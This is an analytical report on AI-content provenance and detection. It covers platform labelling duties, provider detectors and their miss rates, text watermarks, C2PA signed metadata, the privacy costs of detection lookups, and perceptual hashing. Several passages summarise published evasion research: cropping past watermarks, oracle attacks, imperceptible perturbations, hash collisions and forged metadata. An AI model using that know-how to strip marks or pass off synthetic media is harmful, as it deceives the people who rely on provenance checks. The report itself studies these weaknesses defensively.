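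### From reading marks to judging content

The duties differ most in what the platform's software has to examine.

| Duty | Where it applies | What the software examines |
|---|---|---|
| No general duty to look | EU | Nothing, unless the platform chooses to |
| Act on a user's declaration | China's second group | Only the user's answer |
| Read a standard mark | California; China's first group | The record attached to the file |
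| Verify a declaration | India | The content, whenever the record doesn't settle the question |
| Judge unmarked content | China's third group, if the platform looks | The content itself |

Requiring platforms to verify users' declarations is close to requiring them to judge unmarked content. The rule is meant to catch users who declare an AI picture as real, and they are likely to have removed the mark. To find them, a platform has to run a classifier on every picture that users declare as real, which will be most pictures.

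An Indian platform could argue that "reasonable and proportionate" measures mean reading standard marks and no more, because classifiers make too many mistakes. That interpretation would bring India's duty down to about California's level. But the platform is also responsible for any synthetic content that appears without a label and could lose its safe harbour, so it will probably choose to inspect more.

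A classifier also makes it harder to know what the platform is searching for. Anyone can read the C2PA standard and see which record the software looks for. But a platform can retrain a classifier to flag other kinds of pictures, and the person posting would see no difference.

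## Detectors that run on the provider's server

The best-known detectors that AI providers offer to the public require users to upload the content they want to check. If the neighbour uses one on the picture of the burning school, a copy goes to a company such as Google, OpenAI, Meta or TikTok.

### What the tools accept and what their operators keep

The EBU (2026) described the main tools after the summer, and Google and OpenAI publish rules for their own.

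| Tool | Marks it finds | What people can submit | Limits on use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's SynthID Detector | SynthID watermarks from Google, OpenAI, Nvidia and Kakao, with Apple to follow | Images, video, audio | A daily limit and a ban on bulk checks by software |
| Google's Gemini assistant | Google's own SynthID watermarks, and Content Credentials | Images, video, audio | About ten checks of each type in 24 hours |
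| OpenAI's verification page | OpenAI's SynthID watermarks and Content Credentials | Images, audio, PDFs | One file at a time |
| Meta's detector | Meta's own watermark, Content Seal | Images, video, audio or a public link | A daily limit |
| TikTok's detector | Metadata and watermarks from TikTok and four other apps of its owner, ByteDance | Images, video | 20 MB per image, 100 MB per video |

Google handles a picture differently depending on where the neighbour submits it. SynthID Detector only looks for a watermark, and Google deletes the upload afterwards. Gemini is a general-purpose chatbot, so the neighbour has to sign in, attach the picture to a chat and ask whether AI made it. Gemini looks for the watermark and also uses "its own reasoning" to add context, so an AI model interprets what the picture shows (Kohli and Richardson, 2025, *How we're bringing AI image verification to the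 Gemini app*). Google's help page for the feature, *Verify AI-generated images, videos, and audio*, lists no separate deletion period for these checks, so the usual rules for Gemini chats presumably apply. People can also check files from Google Search and Chrome (Google DeepMind, *Google SynthID*).

Anyone can upload a file to OpenAI's page, PetaPixel's *OpenAI Gets Serious About Detecting Fake Images* (2026) reports. OpenAI promises to process the file only to look for OpenAI's marks, not to train models on it, and not to store it "unless legally required". The same promises cover an interface that lets developers build the check into their own software. The interface is free up to a limit. Newsrooms, fact-checkers, researchers and regulators can apply for a higher limit, but companies that want it for commercial fraud prevention can't.

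Meta's and TikTok's detectors are newer, and both companies call them previews. Meta has signed the Code of Practice, which commits it to deleting uploads immediately. California's limits on reusing what people submit should apply to both companies. If someone gives Meta a link instead of a file, Meta learns which web address that person was looking at.

Rijo reports that people had used the check in the Gemini app 50 million times by 19 May 2026, six months after its launch, or roughly 280,000 times a day. By October Google was counting a million verification requests a day. That is still small compared with the amount of AI content in circulation. *Google rolls out public AI detection tool as watermarking race heats up* (2026) reports that Google had by then marked over 180 billion images and videos. A year of checks at the October rate would equal about 0.2% of that number.

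### How often the detectors miss

*Meta AI image detector fails to identify some of its own* (Vyas and Davis, 2026) describes a Reuters test of 40 images made with Muse Image, Meta's image generator. Meta's detector recognised all 40 originals. When Reuters cropped the images to between a third and a half of their original size, the detector missed 22 of them (55%). Because the sample is small, the true miss rate for such crops could plausibly be anywhere from about 40% to 70%. Meta replied that the tool was a preview and that heavy cropping can destroy the signal.

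Meta was more confident in its advice to users. Engadget's *Meta built an AI detection tool to ID images and video* quotes Meta's explanation that a negative result makes it "unlikely" that Meta's AI processed the image. This is too strong for a heavily cropped picture. Suppose the neighbour initially thinks there is an even chance that Muse Image made the picture of the school. If the detector misses 55% of Muse Image pictures cropped this heavily and never flags pictures from other sources, a negative result only lowers that chance to about 35%.

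Other providers did no better in a broader test. In August 2026, the news site Indicator and the human-rights group WITNESS looked for detectors from thirteen large providers. Indicator's *AI generators are now required to offer detection tools* reports that seven appeared to have no dedicated public detector. Of the others, only one recognised every image its own company's generator had made. The EBU also saw SynthID fail on a photograph of a screen showing an AI image, and people often share pictures by photographing a screen.

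The neighbour loses as much privacy when a check does not detect AI content as when it does, because the provider receives the picture either way. A failed check also gives the neighbour a reason to try another provider's detector, and that provider would then receive the picture too.

### The case for a server

The best argument for keeping detectors on servers is that some of them contain a secret key. OpenAI's text detector, for instance, needs the same key that the company's models use to create the watermark. If OpenAI published the detector with the key inside, someone could extract the key and use it to remove the watermark from AI text or add it to text a person wrote. Adding it is worse, since that would let a malicious person fabricate evidence of AI use against anyone.

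Accounts and quotas on a server also slow oracle attacks, which work even without the key. At Gemini's limit of ten images a day, an attacker who needed a thousand answers from the detector would have to wait a hundred days or open a hundred accounts. Before Google opened SynthID Detector to the public, its *SynthID Detector onboarding form* limited access to journalists and verification professionals, and required a corporate email address linked to a Google account "for security reasons".

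However, Privacy Pass, an internet standard for anonymous tokens, lets a server enforce a quota without identifying who sent each request. Google could issue each account ten tokens a day and then accept them without knowing whose they were. It would still receive the pictures, but it couldn't tell from the login who sent each one.

A detector on a server is also easier to keep up to date. When Apple's pictures start to carry SynthID, Google can update its detector once for everyone. A detector on a phone would miss those pictures until the phone's owner installed an update. If attackers learn to strip a watermark, the provider can respond without waiting for millions of people to update their phones.

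Finally, the neighbour decides what to submit, so Google sees the picture of the school but none of the others in the chat. EU and California law both restrict what Google can do with the upload. Someone who checks one public picture a month and doesn't mind Google knowing about it loses very little privacy.

This last argument applies only to tools that people use themselves. Google bans bulk checking on its public website, but it is testing a Content Detection API, which lets businesses send media to Google's cloud automatically. InfoQ's *Google Expands SynthID Adoption for AI Watermarking, Previews Content Detection API* (2026) names Shutterstock, Snap and Canva among the first testers and says the API is meant to help businesses manage media "across their own platforms". If Snap used the API on its users' posts, Google would process pictures whose owners had never asked for a check. The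 law wouldn't require Snap to do this except in places that impose duties on platforms, but it wouldn't generally forbid it either.

### What an upload gives away

Users can't confirm that a provider has deleted a file, so they have to trust the company or rely on regulators to check. Google and OpenAI have strong reasons to delete files as promised, since they would otherwise risk fines and bad publicity, but a logging mistake or an intruder on the server could still expose files.

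OpenAI's exception for storage that is "legally required" matters because courts do override deletion policies. In May 2025, a federal court in New York ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT output it would otherwise have deleted, because the output might be evidence in a copyright case brought by The New York Times and other publishers. The order concerned chats, but a similar one could cover detector uploads, and the people who submitted them might not find out until much later.

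A provider that deletes a picture may still hold a record of who submitted it. Suppose an employee leaks a photograph of a chemical spill inside a factory, and the factory's owner wants to know who had a copy. A journalist who received the photograph logs in to SynthID Detector and checks it before publishing. Google then holds a signature of the file for 24 hours. If the signature can be matched to an account, anyone with a copy of the photograph and a court order could ask Google which accounts had submitted it. The main protection is that a day is a short time to obtain such an order. Traffic logs that a provider keeps for security could last longer, though they may not identify the file.

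The providers' advice on accuracy makes the privacy problem worse. Google asks users for the highest-quality version of a file, and OpenAI recommends the original export, without cropping or conversion. An original phone photograph often includes the time and place it was taken, which a screenshot would leave out. Users could blur faces first, but anyone who follows this advice will send the whole unblurred file.

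### One picture and thirteen detectors

Simons points out that Gemini can find only Google's watermarks and OpenAI's detection page can find only OpenAI's. Someone checking a file is therefore likely to try one detector after another, and each one gives another company a copy of the file.

Suppose *n* providers each run their own detector. If the picture carries no mark, the neighbour discloses it *n* times and gets *n* negative answers. If it carries one provider's mark, and the neighbour tries the detectors in random order and stops at the first positive answer, the average number of disclosures is (*n* + 1)/2. With thirteen providers, as in Indicator's test, the neighbour discloses an unmarked picture thirteen times and a marked one seven times on average. A real photograph of real people therefore goes to more companies, on average, than a marked AI picture does.

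With a signpost, the phone sends a marked picture to only one detector. An unmarked picture has no signpost, so the phone has no reason to send it to anyone. Disclosures of the real photograph therefore fall from thirteen to zero.

| | Without a signpost | With a signpost |
|---|---|---|
| AI picture marked by one of 13 providers | 7 on average | 1 |
| Real photograph without a mark | 13 | 0 |

This works only while the signpost is intact. If somebody removes it but leaves the watermark, the phone will find nothing, and a neighbour who is still suspicious may go back to trying all thirteen.

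Trying many detectors also produces more false flags. If each detector wrongly flags 0.1% of unmarked pictures, and their errors are independent, a real photograph has about a 1.3% chance of being flagged by at least one of thirteen detectors. If all 103 companies that had signed the provider part of the Code by November ran separate detectors, the chance would be almost 10%.

A shared detector such as Google's also reduces the number of disclosures, since one upload covers four companies. But Google then receives pictures that people suspect came from OpenAI, Nvidia or Kakao, and learns something about how widely its competitors' pictures spread.

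### Why the public can't check text

None of the tools in the first table checks text for a watermark, although the EU requires providers to mark text too. OpenAI's text watermark is textGrain. A language model writes by assigning a probability to every possible next token and drawing one at random. textGrain produces several altered versions of these probabilities, which average out to the originals, and a secret key selects the version the model draws from. A detector with the key can test whether a passage follows the selected versions more often than chance would explain.

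Watermark detection needs a fair amount of text, and the model must have had a real choice of words when writing it. Rijo (2026) reports in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* that the detector catches about 80% of 200-token passages, or roughly 150 English words, at a false positive rate of 1%. If someone changes a quarter of the words, it catches 17%. When OpenAI compared the 24 official EU languages at the same false positive rate, the detector caught 69% of the Spanish samples and 42% of the Romanian ones. OpenAI later strengthened the watermark for the weaker languages.

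These rates would make a public detector risky in, say, a school. Suppose a teacher checks 1,000 short answers, 100 of them written by ChatGPT. If the students copied those answers unchanged, the detector flags about 80 of them and wrongly flags about nine honest answers, so roughly one flag in ten is a mistake. If the students changed a quarter of the words, it catches 17 and still flags the nine honest answers, so about a third of the accused students would be innocent. Longer essays would give better results, but students who cheat have a strong reason to edit.

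A correct flag can also be unfair. Anthropic has marked text from its Claude models worldwide since 2 August 2026. Stan notes in *Claude watermark marks more than the EU AI Act asks* (2026) that the mark also appears on text that Claude only proofread or translated. The Act exempts grammar correction, but Anthropic applies the watermark as the model writes, when it can't tell a corrected draft from a new one. Mike Masnick argues in Techdirt's *The EU Wanted A Deepfake Detector. It Got An AI Scarlet Letter* (2026) that people hostile to AI will use detectors to accuse people who use AI reasonably.

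OpenAI is opening its text detector in phases because of the technology's limits, according to its *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* (2026). So far the company accepts applications only from research, academic and similar institutions that study text watermarks, and it decides case by case. A teacher or newsroom that just wants to check a document can't use the detector. OpenAI plans to release textGrain as open-source software, but nobody could use it to check text from ChatGPT without the company's secret key. Anthropic hadn't released a detector by mid-August.

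Byrne (2026), in *Despite the EU AI Act's watermarking rule, AI firms struggle*, reports that Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist who worked on text watermarking at OpenAI, was "gratified" that the EU passed the law but "disappointed" that the public still had no effective detection tools. The article appeared on 2 December, the day the grace period for older AI systems ended.

The providers' caution is reasonable, because a public text detector would often accuse the wrong person. It also keeps people from pasting private letters and messages into a provider's website to check them for a watermark. But many will still want an answer and will turn to commercial tools such as Pangram, which use classifiers to judge the style of the writing. Those companies then receive the text, and the privacy rules that the Code and California's Act set for providers' own detectors don't apply to companies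 that sell detectors but don't generate content.

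## Signed metadata read on the user's device

A phone can check Content Credentials without contacting a server, but some checking programs contact one anyway. The credentials are also often gone by the time a picture reaches the person who wants to check it.

The EU's Code of Practice requires signed metadata without naming a standard, but IPTC, the standards body for the news media, argues that only C2PA meets its criteria.

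### How the check works

Suppose an image generator made the picture of the burning school. C2PA's *Content Credentials*, the technical specification, uses the word "manifest" for the signed record. The generator's software builds one in four steps:

1. It writes a set of statements about the picture, known as assertions. One states that an AI model created it. Others can give the time or the software, or contain a thumbnail.
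2. It computes a hash of the file and stores it as another assertion, the "hard binding", which ties the manifest to this exact file.
3. It lists the assertions, each with its own hash, in a document called the claim.
4. It signs the claim with the provider's secret key and adds a certificate, in which a certificate authority vouches for the owner of the key.

The hash in the second step skips the bytes that hold the manifest, since a file can't contain its own hash.

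The neighbour's phone follows the same chain in reverse. It finds the newest manifest in the file, checks the signature on the claim, and traces the certificate to an authority on C2PA's trust list. Then it recomputes the hash of each assertion, and finally the hash of the picture, and compares them with the recorded hashes. If someone has changed a pixel, the picture's hash no longer matches. If they have rewritten the statement about AI, that assertion's hash no longer matches, and correcting the hash in the claim invalidates the signature.

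A phone can check signed metadata offline if it already has a copy of the trust list. Offline checking is one of C2PA's design goals, and the specification requires checking programs to reject a manifest that keeps its hard binding on a remote server. A manifest may link to other data online, but fetching that data is optional, and a failed fetch can't invalidate the manifest.

When somebody edits the picture in a program that supports the standard, the program adds its own manifest and keeps the earlier ones. The phone can check the earlier signatures, but it has no copy of the earlier picture to compare with the earlier hash, so it has to rely on the editing program's record of what changed.

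C2PA (2025) calls a record "valid and trusted" if nobody has tampered with it and its signer is associated with a known trust list. This status doesn't establish that the record is true, because a trusted signer can still sign something false.

The hash may also leave out data other than the manifest. In *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media*, a security analysis of C2PA, Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues (2026) examined pictures from Google's Pixel 10 Pro phone, where the hash left out the location. This lets people delete their location without breaking the signature, but it also let the researchers insert a false location, which a checking program in C2PA's conformance scheme displayed without a warning. The researchers propose extra signatures for the parts that people may want to delete.

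### Requests that leave the phone

If someone steals a signing key, the certificate authority revokes the certificate, and phones need a way to find out. A phone can ask the authority about one certificate, using a protocol called OCSP, or download a list of all revoked certificates and search it locally. C2PA allows only OCSP and makes the check optional out of concern for privacy. Golaszewski and colleagues rightly object that downloaded lists are better for privacy. An authority that answers an OCSP query learns the phone's internet address, the time, and which certificate the picture carries, whereas one that provides a list learns only that someone requested it.

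A query about a certificate reveals more when fewer pictures share that certificate. If an AI provider signs all its pictures with one certificate, a query reveals only that someone at a certain address has a picture from that provider. A certificate that belongs to one camera points to the camera's owner. If a camera uses a new certificate for every photograph to prevent anyone from linking the photographs to each other, each query identifies a single photograph.

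The signer can avoid the query by fetching the certificate's status when signing the file and storing it there, as C2PA's security guidance describes. But a status from the day of signing won't reflect a theft discovered later. Adam Horshack showed how to make a Nikon Z6 III camera sign an AI image, and Nikon revoked the camera's certificate in November 2025. Months later, Adobe's checking tool still reported the signature as valid, another tool reported it as invalid, and neither mentioned the revocation. A downloaded list of revoked certificates would solve this without revealing anything about the picture, but C2PA would have to change its rules first. The April 2026 version of the rules addressed none of the researchers' concerns, although the previous version had adopted some of their suggestions.

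The second kind of request recovers a manifest that someone has stripped. A provider can store a copy of the manifest in an online repository and either put a watermark in the picture that points to the copy or register the picture's fingerprint. C2PA defines a standard interface for these lookups, which accepts three kinds of query.

| What the phone sends | What the repository learns, besides the address and time |
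|---|---|
| The value read from a watermark | Which marked picture somebody is checking |
| A fingerprint | A code for the picture, whether or not the picture is marked |
| The file | The picture itself |

A watermark query is clearly better than a fingerprint query or sending the file, because an ordinary photograph contains no such watermark and the phone has nothing to look up. With fingerprints, the phone has to send a query for every picture, including private ones, and fingerprints computed without a secret key can reveal a picture's content. Sending the file is no better than using a provider's detector.

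With Adobe's *CAI Soft binding resolution API*, a program extracts an identifier from a picture's watermark and asks Adobe for the matching manifest. Someone could have copied the watermark from a different picture, so C2PA suggests storing a fingerprint in the manifest. The phone can compute the picture's fingerprint and compare it with the stored one, without sending either.

Even the watermark query can leave a record. C2PA's preferred request format puts the watermark's value in the web address, which servers routinely log. If the phone doesn't know which repository to query, it may first query a directory service, whose operator then learns of the check too. In one of C2PA's examples, a browser fetches the manifest when the user clicks on an icon. In another, software that the user has configured queries several repositories automatically. Automatic queries would reveal to the repositories'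 operators marked pictures that the neighbour merely scrolled past. A private lookup could hide the identifier from the repository, but the standard interface doesn't include one.

The human-rights group WITNESS has warned about these logs. Techdirt's *How AI Watermark Mandates Could Unmask Journalists Who Never Touched AI* quotes its 2026 report, which notes that C2PA's specifications include no consent mechanism, opt-out or disclosure requirement for such requests. A reader who checks a leaked video could leave a record linking their internet address to it. This criticism of the lookups is fair, but it doesn't apply to a program that reads the manifest in the file, uses a stored trust list and makes no requests.

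### How often the record survives sharing

Researchers and journalists have posted AI content to social media and counted the labels that appeared. Indicator did this with 516 posts in 2025, and with over 200 images and videos for *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress* in March 2026. The Washington Post tested one video made with OpenAI's Sora for *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025). In the newest test, *Drowning in AI Slop* (2026), Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues uploaded 17 files from ten AI tools on 21 September 2026 and looked for labels 24 hours later.

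| Test | Platforms | AI posts labelled |
|---|---|---|
| Indicator, October 2025 | Five | 169 of 516 (33%) |
| The Washington Post, October 2025 | Eight | 1 of 8 |
| Indicator, March 2026 | Five | 67% on LinkedIn and Pinterest, about 50% on YouTube, a third on TikTok, 14% on Instagram |
| Rijsbosch and colleagues, September 2026 | Four | 36 of 59 (61%) |

The figures suggest progress, but the tests used different files and platforms. Indicator's two audits are the easiest to compare, and every platform except Instagram improved between them. Instagram still did best in September, labeling 14 of 17 files, compared with 10 of 17 on TikTok, 7 of 17 on X and 5 of 8 on YouTube. Fifteen of the 17 files carried a machine-readable mark, so the platforms missed many of these marks.

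Results also vary with the tool that made the file. In March, YouTube, LinkedIn and Pinterest labelled everything from OpenAI's models, according to IPTC's *AI disclosure on social media*. In September, YouTube did not label the one OpenAI video it received. Meta's own image generator wasn't attaching Content Credentials when Indicator tested it in March.

A platform can read the manifest during upload, show a label and then discard the manifest, and viewers then have to take the platform's word for the label. All eight platforms in the Washington Post's test removed the manifest from the video. Rijsbosch and colleagues downloaded their posts where the platforms allowed it and found that most of the original marks were gone. The exceptions were the signals that OpenAI's and Google's detection tools look for, presumably SynthID watermarks. So the mark that a phone could check by itself tends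 to disappear, leaving one that can be checked only by sending the file to a provider's server.

Platforms can keep signed records if they want to. TikTok consistently added its own signed record to files it had labelled, so the label could stay with a downloaded copy. From January 2027, California's ban on stripping provenance data should push other platforms to keep such records too.

Andy Parsons, who leads Adobe's work on content authenticity, told Indicator in 2025 that platforms sometimes use C2PA data internally without displaying it. This is the worst arrangement for privacy, because the company learns where the picture came from and the viewer doesn't.

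Even platforms that read metadata records well will miss people who want to deceive. Rijsbosch and colleagues also examined 400 posts found by searching for topics such as war, floods and Trump, and identified 43 realistic deepfakes. Only 14 of these carried a platform's AI label. The sample is small, and the researchers may have missed the best fakes, but the result fits the suspicion that labels are rarest where they matter most. Platforms are therefore tempted to go beyond reading records. In November, X was testing automatic labels for posts that may be AI-generated, according to *X experiments with expanded AI transparency labels* (Hutchinson, 2026). X doesn't disclose its detection methods.

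These audits used posts, and none of them shows what happens to a picture in a private chat.

### What the record reveals about people

A manifest can include a person's name. CAWG's *Identity Assertion*, an extension to C2PA, binds a named person or organisation to a particular file. In one of WITNESS's fictional scenarios, a documentary filmmaker enters her name, email address and country when she installs her editing software. By default, the software adds her account details to everything she exports, and the setting to turn this off is hard to find in an advanced menu. When she later tries to send a clip anonymously to a press freedom group, the file includes her name.

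C2PA responds to such concerns that identity is optional. The specification strongly encourages companies to let creators control what the record includes, and it allows later programs to redact assertions. The program overwrites the unwanted assertion with zeros and lists the deletion in its own signed claim. If the neighbour blurs a face in a photograph, for example, an old thumbnail in the earlier manifest could still show the face until a program redacts the thumbnail. However, a program can't redact its own assertions, and people have to know that there is something to remove.

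Kaye and Dixon (2025) point out in *Privacy, Identity and Trust in C2PA*, a review for the World Privacy Forum, that the absence of C2PA metadata can itself lower trust in a file. If news sites and platforms come to favour signed pictures, a witness who removes the metadata to stay anonymous will be easier to dismiss. Kaye told Fortune in *Big Tech's C2PA content credentials standard for fighting deepfakes* (2025) that people who think of C2PA as a labelling system may overlook the layers of identifiable information in it.

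A record without a name can still identify someone if the signing key is distinctive. *Signing Right Away* (2025), a proposal for trustworthy cameras, would have each device sign with its own key. Anyone could then link all the pictures from one camera, and a single picture published under the owner's name would connect the owner to the rest. WITNESS describes a subtler version, in which a human-rights organisation signs its public videos with a rare tool, and a government finds the same tool's signature on anonymous footage from a war zone. *Privacy for C2PA signers* (Paquin, 2026) describes remedies ranging from pseudonyms to full anonymity.

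AI providers don't need to identify users to sign pictures. One company key can sign every picture that a generator makes, and the law requires the mark to identify the generator, not the user. The harder problem is the unique identifier that California requires in the mark.

According to the California Assembly committee's analysis of SB 1000, the original version of California's Act distinguished "system provenance data", which could not be reasonably linked to a particular user, from "personal provenance data", which included unique information about a device, system or service that could be. Providers generally couldn't retain personal provenance data from files that people uploaded to their detectors. The definition of that data excluded anything inside a digital signature, so it would not have covered a certificate that identified one person's camera. The June version of SB 1000 dropped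 the definition, and the Act now protects "personal information" instead.

An identifier can be traced to a user only if the provider keeps a record linking the two. Under either wording, a provider can therefore meet both demands by giving each picture a random number and keeping no list of who received it. C2PA manifests already have unique labels that could serve this purpose. But the Act doesn't require this, and a company that investigates abuse will want the list.

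Deleting the list may not be enough, because California also requires the metadata to include the time of creation. If a generator makes 10,000 pictures a day, or one every 8.6 seconds on average, a time stamp precise to the second will usually match a single entry in the provider's ordinary usage logs, and so a single account. At 10 million pictures a day, about 116 would share each time stamp, but the provider could still identify the right one if it had stored users' prompts. Rounding the time to the hour would help, if regulators accepted it.

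Unlike metadata, an identifier in a watermark would follow the picture through screenshots and reposts, and the user couldn't easily remove it. Since California also wants the mark to be hard to remove, a careless design would amount to a permanent serial number. *Toward Accountable AI-Generated Content on Social Platforms* (2026) proposes deliberately embedding user-identifying information in generated content so that investigators can trace misuse. The safer design is a watermark that indicates only the provider, with any identifier in metadata that the user can remove.

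### Proving an edit without showing the original

If a newspaper blurs a child's face in a signed photograph of a real fire before publishing it, the file changes and the camera's hash no longer matches. The newspaper's editing program can sign a new manifest, but readers then have to trust the program. Publishing the original as well would let readers compare the two pictures, but it would show the child's face.

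A zero-knowledge proof is a piece of data that lets a checker confirm that a statement is true without learning anything else. Here the statement is roughly that the newspaper has an original picture with a valid signature from a particular camera, and that blurring a given rectangle of it produces the published picture. The newspaper's computer uses the original as a secret input and produces the proof. A reader's phone checks the proof against the published picture, the description of the blur and the camera's public key. A forger without a signed original can't produce a valid proof. The same technique can also hide the camera's key by proving only that an authority on the trust list certified it.

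Producing the proof is slow because it has to cover the hash of the entire original as well as the edit. Trisha Datta, Binyi Chen and Dan Boneh tested VerITAS in 2024 on pictures of 30 megapixels, or about 90 megabytes uncompressed. When the signer was a weak device such as a camera, producing each proof took a little over 13 minutes on rented servers and cost about $0.54. When the signer was a powerful computer, such as an AI provider's server, it took just over three minutes and cost $0.13. Checking a proof took less than a second in both cases. Newer systems are probably faster, but they would need to be far faster still for a chat app that sends a picture in a second or two.

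VerITAS gets these speeds partly by replacing the usual hash. C2PA relies on conventional hash functions such as SHA-256, which ordinary processors compute quickly but which require a lot of computation to include in a proof. Cameras and AI providers would have to sign a second value, better suited to proofs, before anyone could use the faster method on their pictures.

Cropping can be handled with less computation if the signer divides the picture into blocks, hashes each one together with a random number, and signs the list of hashes. Someone who crops the picture then passes on the remaining blocks with their random numbers, and only the hashes of the missing ones. The phone can rebuild the list and check the signature, and the random numbers keep anyone from guessing what the missing blocks showed. This works for cutting or blacking out parts of a picture, but blurring, resizing or recompressing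 it breaks the signature.

Either method could let a provider's AI record survive some of the edits that now destroy it, without showing anyone the original. Both work only if the person sharing the picture wants to keep the record, and someone who wants to pass off an AI picture of a burning school as real can leave the proof out.

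## Attack experiments on perceptual hashing

Signed metadata fails when the person sharing a picture removes it. A fingerprint avoids this problem because the provider keeps it and anyone with a copy of the picture can compute it again. In principle, the neighbour's phone could send the provider a short fingerprint without sending the picture of the burning school. Researchers have attacked the leading fingerprinting methods since 2021, mostly because Apple and several governments wanted to use them to find images of child abuse. Their results suggest how often such a lookup would be wrong and how much the fingerprint reveals about the picture.

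### How a picture becomes a short code

Platforms use Meta's PDQ to share lists of harmful images. It computes a fingerprint in three steps:

1. It shrinks the picture to a grid of 64 by 64 brightness values.
2. It describes the grid as a mixture of 256 wave patterns, from broad light and dark areas to finer detail, and measures the strength of each.
3. It writes a 1 for every pattern stronger than the median and a 0 for the others, which makes 256 bits.

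A computer compares two codes by counting the positions where they differ. For example, 10110010 and 10010011 differ in two places. The codes of unrelated pictures usually differ in about half of their 256 bits, and services commonly treat two pictures as a match if 31 or fewer bits differ. A compressed or resized copy keeps almost the same light and dark areas, so its code stays within that limit.

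Apple designed NeuralHash in 2021 to recognise known child sexual abuse material (CSAM) among the photographs people store in iCloud. The Eclectic Light Company's *How Apple intends checking images for CSAM* (2021) explains that Apple trained the system's neural network on pairs of pictures. Some pairs were a picture and an altered copy, and others were two different pictures. The network learned to describe copies with similar numbers. Software then reduces those numbers to a 96-bit code, in which each bit records which side of a fixed dividing plane the picture falls on. Apple counted only identical codes as a match, because the private set intersection protocol it built around NeuralHash tests for equality.

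The third well-known method, Microsoft's PhotoDNA, dates from 2009 and produces a 1,152-bit hash. Abelson and colleagues note that Microsoft shares how PhotoDNA works only under a nondisclosure agreement.

### A registry of everything a generator makes

A registry for AI content would hold the fingerprint of every picture a provider's system makes, whereas a list of abuse images covers pictures that somebody has already examined.

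Filling such a registry is cheap. According to *Watermarks and Fingerprints as Soft Bindings for Content Provenance*, computing PDQ codes costs about $1.29 per million images. At that price, a provider could fingerprint 100 billion images for about $130,000 and store the 3.2 terabytes of codes on one hard drive.

For text, the EU's Code of Practice suggests that providers could log their models' output. Kalpesh Krishna and colleagues tested this idea in 2023 with a database of 15 million passages from a language model. Their detector searched the database for the passage closest in meaning to the text being checked. It recognised 80% to 97% of the model's passages even after another AI model had paraphrased them, and wrongly flagged 1% of human writing. Text watermarks do much worse after heavy editing. But logging requires the provider to keep everything its model writes, or at least a numerical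 summary of each passage's meaning.

The European Commission's Code sets conditions for signatories that keep fingerprints or logs:

- They must record only output, store it securely, and respect the protection of journalists' sources.
- They must show users their logging policy and give them control over what they log, how they store it, who can access it and for how long.
- They must delete logged output as soon as it has served its purpose.

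The Code adds that nothing in this section commits providers to logging prompts.

Two of these conditions fit badly with detection. If users control logging, people who intend to deceive can switch it off. And because a registry is meant to recognise a picture whenever it turns up, it's hard to say when an entry has served its purpose. A provider that deletes entries after a month can't recognise older pictures.

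Leaving prompts out of the log protects users less than it might seem, because an answer often reveals the question. If a chatbot drafts a letter telling an employer about a pregnancy, the log discloses the pregnancy. If the entries also include account names and times, the log is in effect a record of what each person asked the AI to make and when.

A log without names can still expose people. Suppose a reporter asks a chatbot to summarise a leaked memo. The memo's owner could submit the memo to the detector, and a search by meaning might find the summary in the log. The owner would then know that somebody gave the memo to that chatbot, and might go to court to find out who.

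### Edited copies that no longer match

Ordinary edits break many perceptual hash matches. *Watermarks and Fingerprints as Soft Bindings for Content Provenance* tested image fingerprints on a registry of about 99,000 product photographs. PDQ recognised nearly all copies after compression or resizing, but none after a crop that kept 70% of each side or a rotation of 15 degrees. When the picture appeared inside a larger screenshot, the conventional hashes found no copies and the best learned method found 18%. Across all edits, at a strict threshold, PDQ recognised 49.5% of copies, and the best method that a service could legally ship recognised 65%.

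Deliberate evasion can work with changes that nobody would notice. The early studies established this for abuse scanning:

- Struppek and colleagues showed in 2022 that imperceptible changes, and some ordinary edits, gave a picture a different NeuralHash code.
- Jain, Cretu and de Montjoye attacked several hashes the same year, including PDQ, without using any knowledge of their inner workings. They got more than 99.9% of images past the check. They also estimated that a threshold loose enough to make the attack much harder would flag over a billion images a day.

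Newer hashes that rely on neural networks are also vulnerable to attack. In *Double Down on Defense*, Sun, Kim and colleagues (2026) attacked eight of them at three strengths. Attackers who knew everything about the system succeeded 98.6% of the time on average, and every time against NeuralHash. Attackers without inside knowledge succeeded 20.6% of the time, and 35.2% against NeuralHash.

Conventional hashes such as PDQ withstand slightly stronger attacks than learned methods do. In the benchmark of openly available tools, changing each pixel by at most 2 of 256 brightness levels evaded every learned method. PDQ missed 22% of the altered pictures at that limit and 97% when the limit was 8 levels.

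Sun and colleagues also offer the most promising defence so far, which cut the success rate of fully informed attackers to 11.8%. Before publication, software alters the picture slightly to make its code harder to change. At matching time, the system adds random noise to the stored and submitted pictures, compares them many times and takes the majority result.

The first part suits AI providers well because they release the pictures themselves, but it can't be applied to abuse images already in circulation. For some hashes, the alteration is also visible. The second part raises a privacy problem because it needs either the stored pictures or the codes of many noisy versions of each, and a plain registry of short codes contains neither.

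The 11.8% average also makes the defence look more effective than it was, because it includes C-PDQ, a model that other researchers trained in 2025 to imitate PDQ with mathematical guarantees against evasion. With the defence in place, no attack got past C-PDQ, but in the tested configuration C-PDQ also matched every pair of unrelated pictures. Without C-PDQ, the average is 13.5%.

A public AI detector has to report its result, whereas an iPhone under Apple's design would not have revealed whether a photograph matched the list. Evaders can therefore use the detector's results to mount oracle attacks on fingerprints, just as they can on watermarks.

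### Real photographs that match

A registry of AI output can flag a real photograph without any attack. Suppose somebody photographs a school and uses an AI tool to add a small fire to the roof. The provider registers the altered picture, and because its fingerprint is close to that of the original photograph, the original matches the registry too.

In the same benchmark, the learned copy detector SSCD matched 99% of edited pictures to their originals when the edit covered 1% of the image, and 33% when it covered a quarter. A match from a fingerprint that tolerates small edits doesn't show which version is the original.

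Someone could also cause a false match on purpose. If a newspaper publishes a real photograph of a fire, an opponent could make a trivial edit to it with a provider's AI tool and let the provider register the result. The newspaper's unedited photograph would then match the registry. The similar trick with watermarks does less harm because only the edited copy carries the mark. A provider could leave trivial edits out of the registry, since EU law doesn't require it to mark them, but its software would have to classify every edit as trivial or not.

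Attacks on the hashes themselves produce matches between unrelated pictures. When Apple announced its plan to use NeuralHash in August 2021, the algorithm was already on iPhones. Within two weeks, developers had extracted it and published pairs of unrelated images with identical hashes. Struppek and colleagues later produced such collisions with changes too small to see. In 2023, Prokos and colleagues altered pictures so that their PhotoDNA or PDQ hashes matched that of a chosen target.

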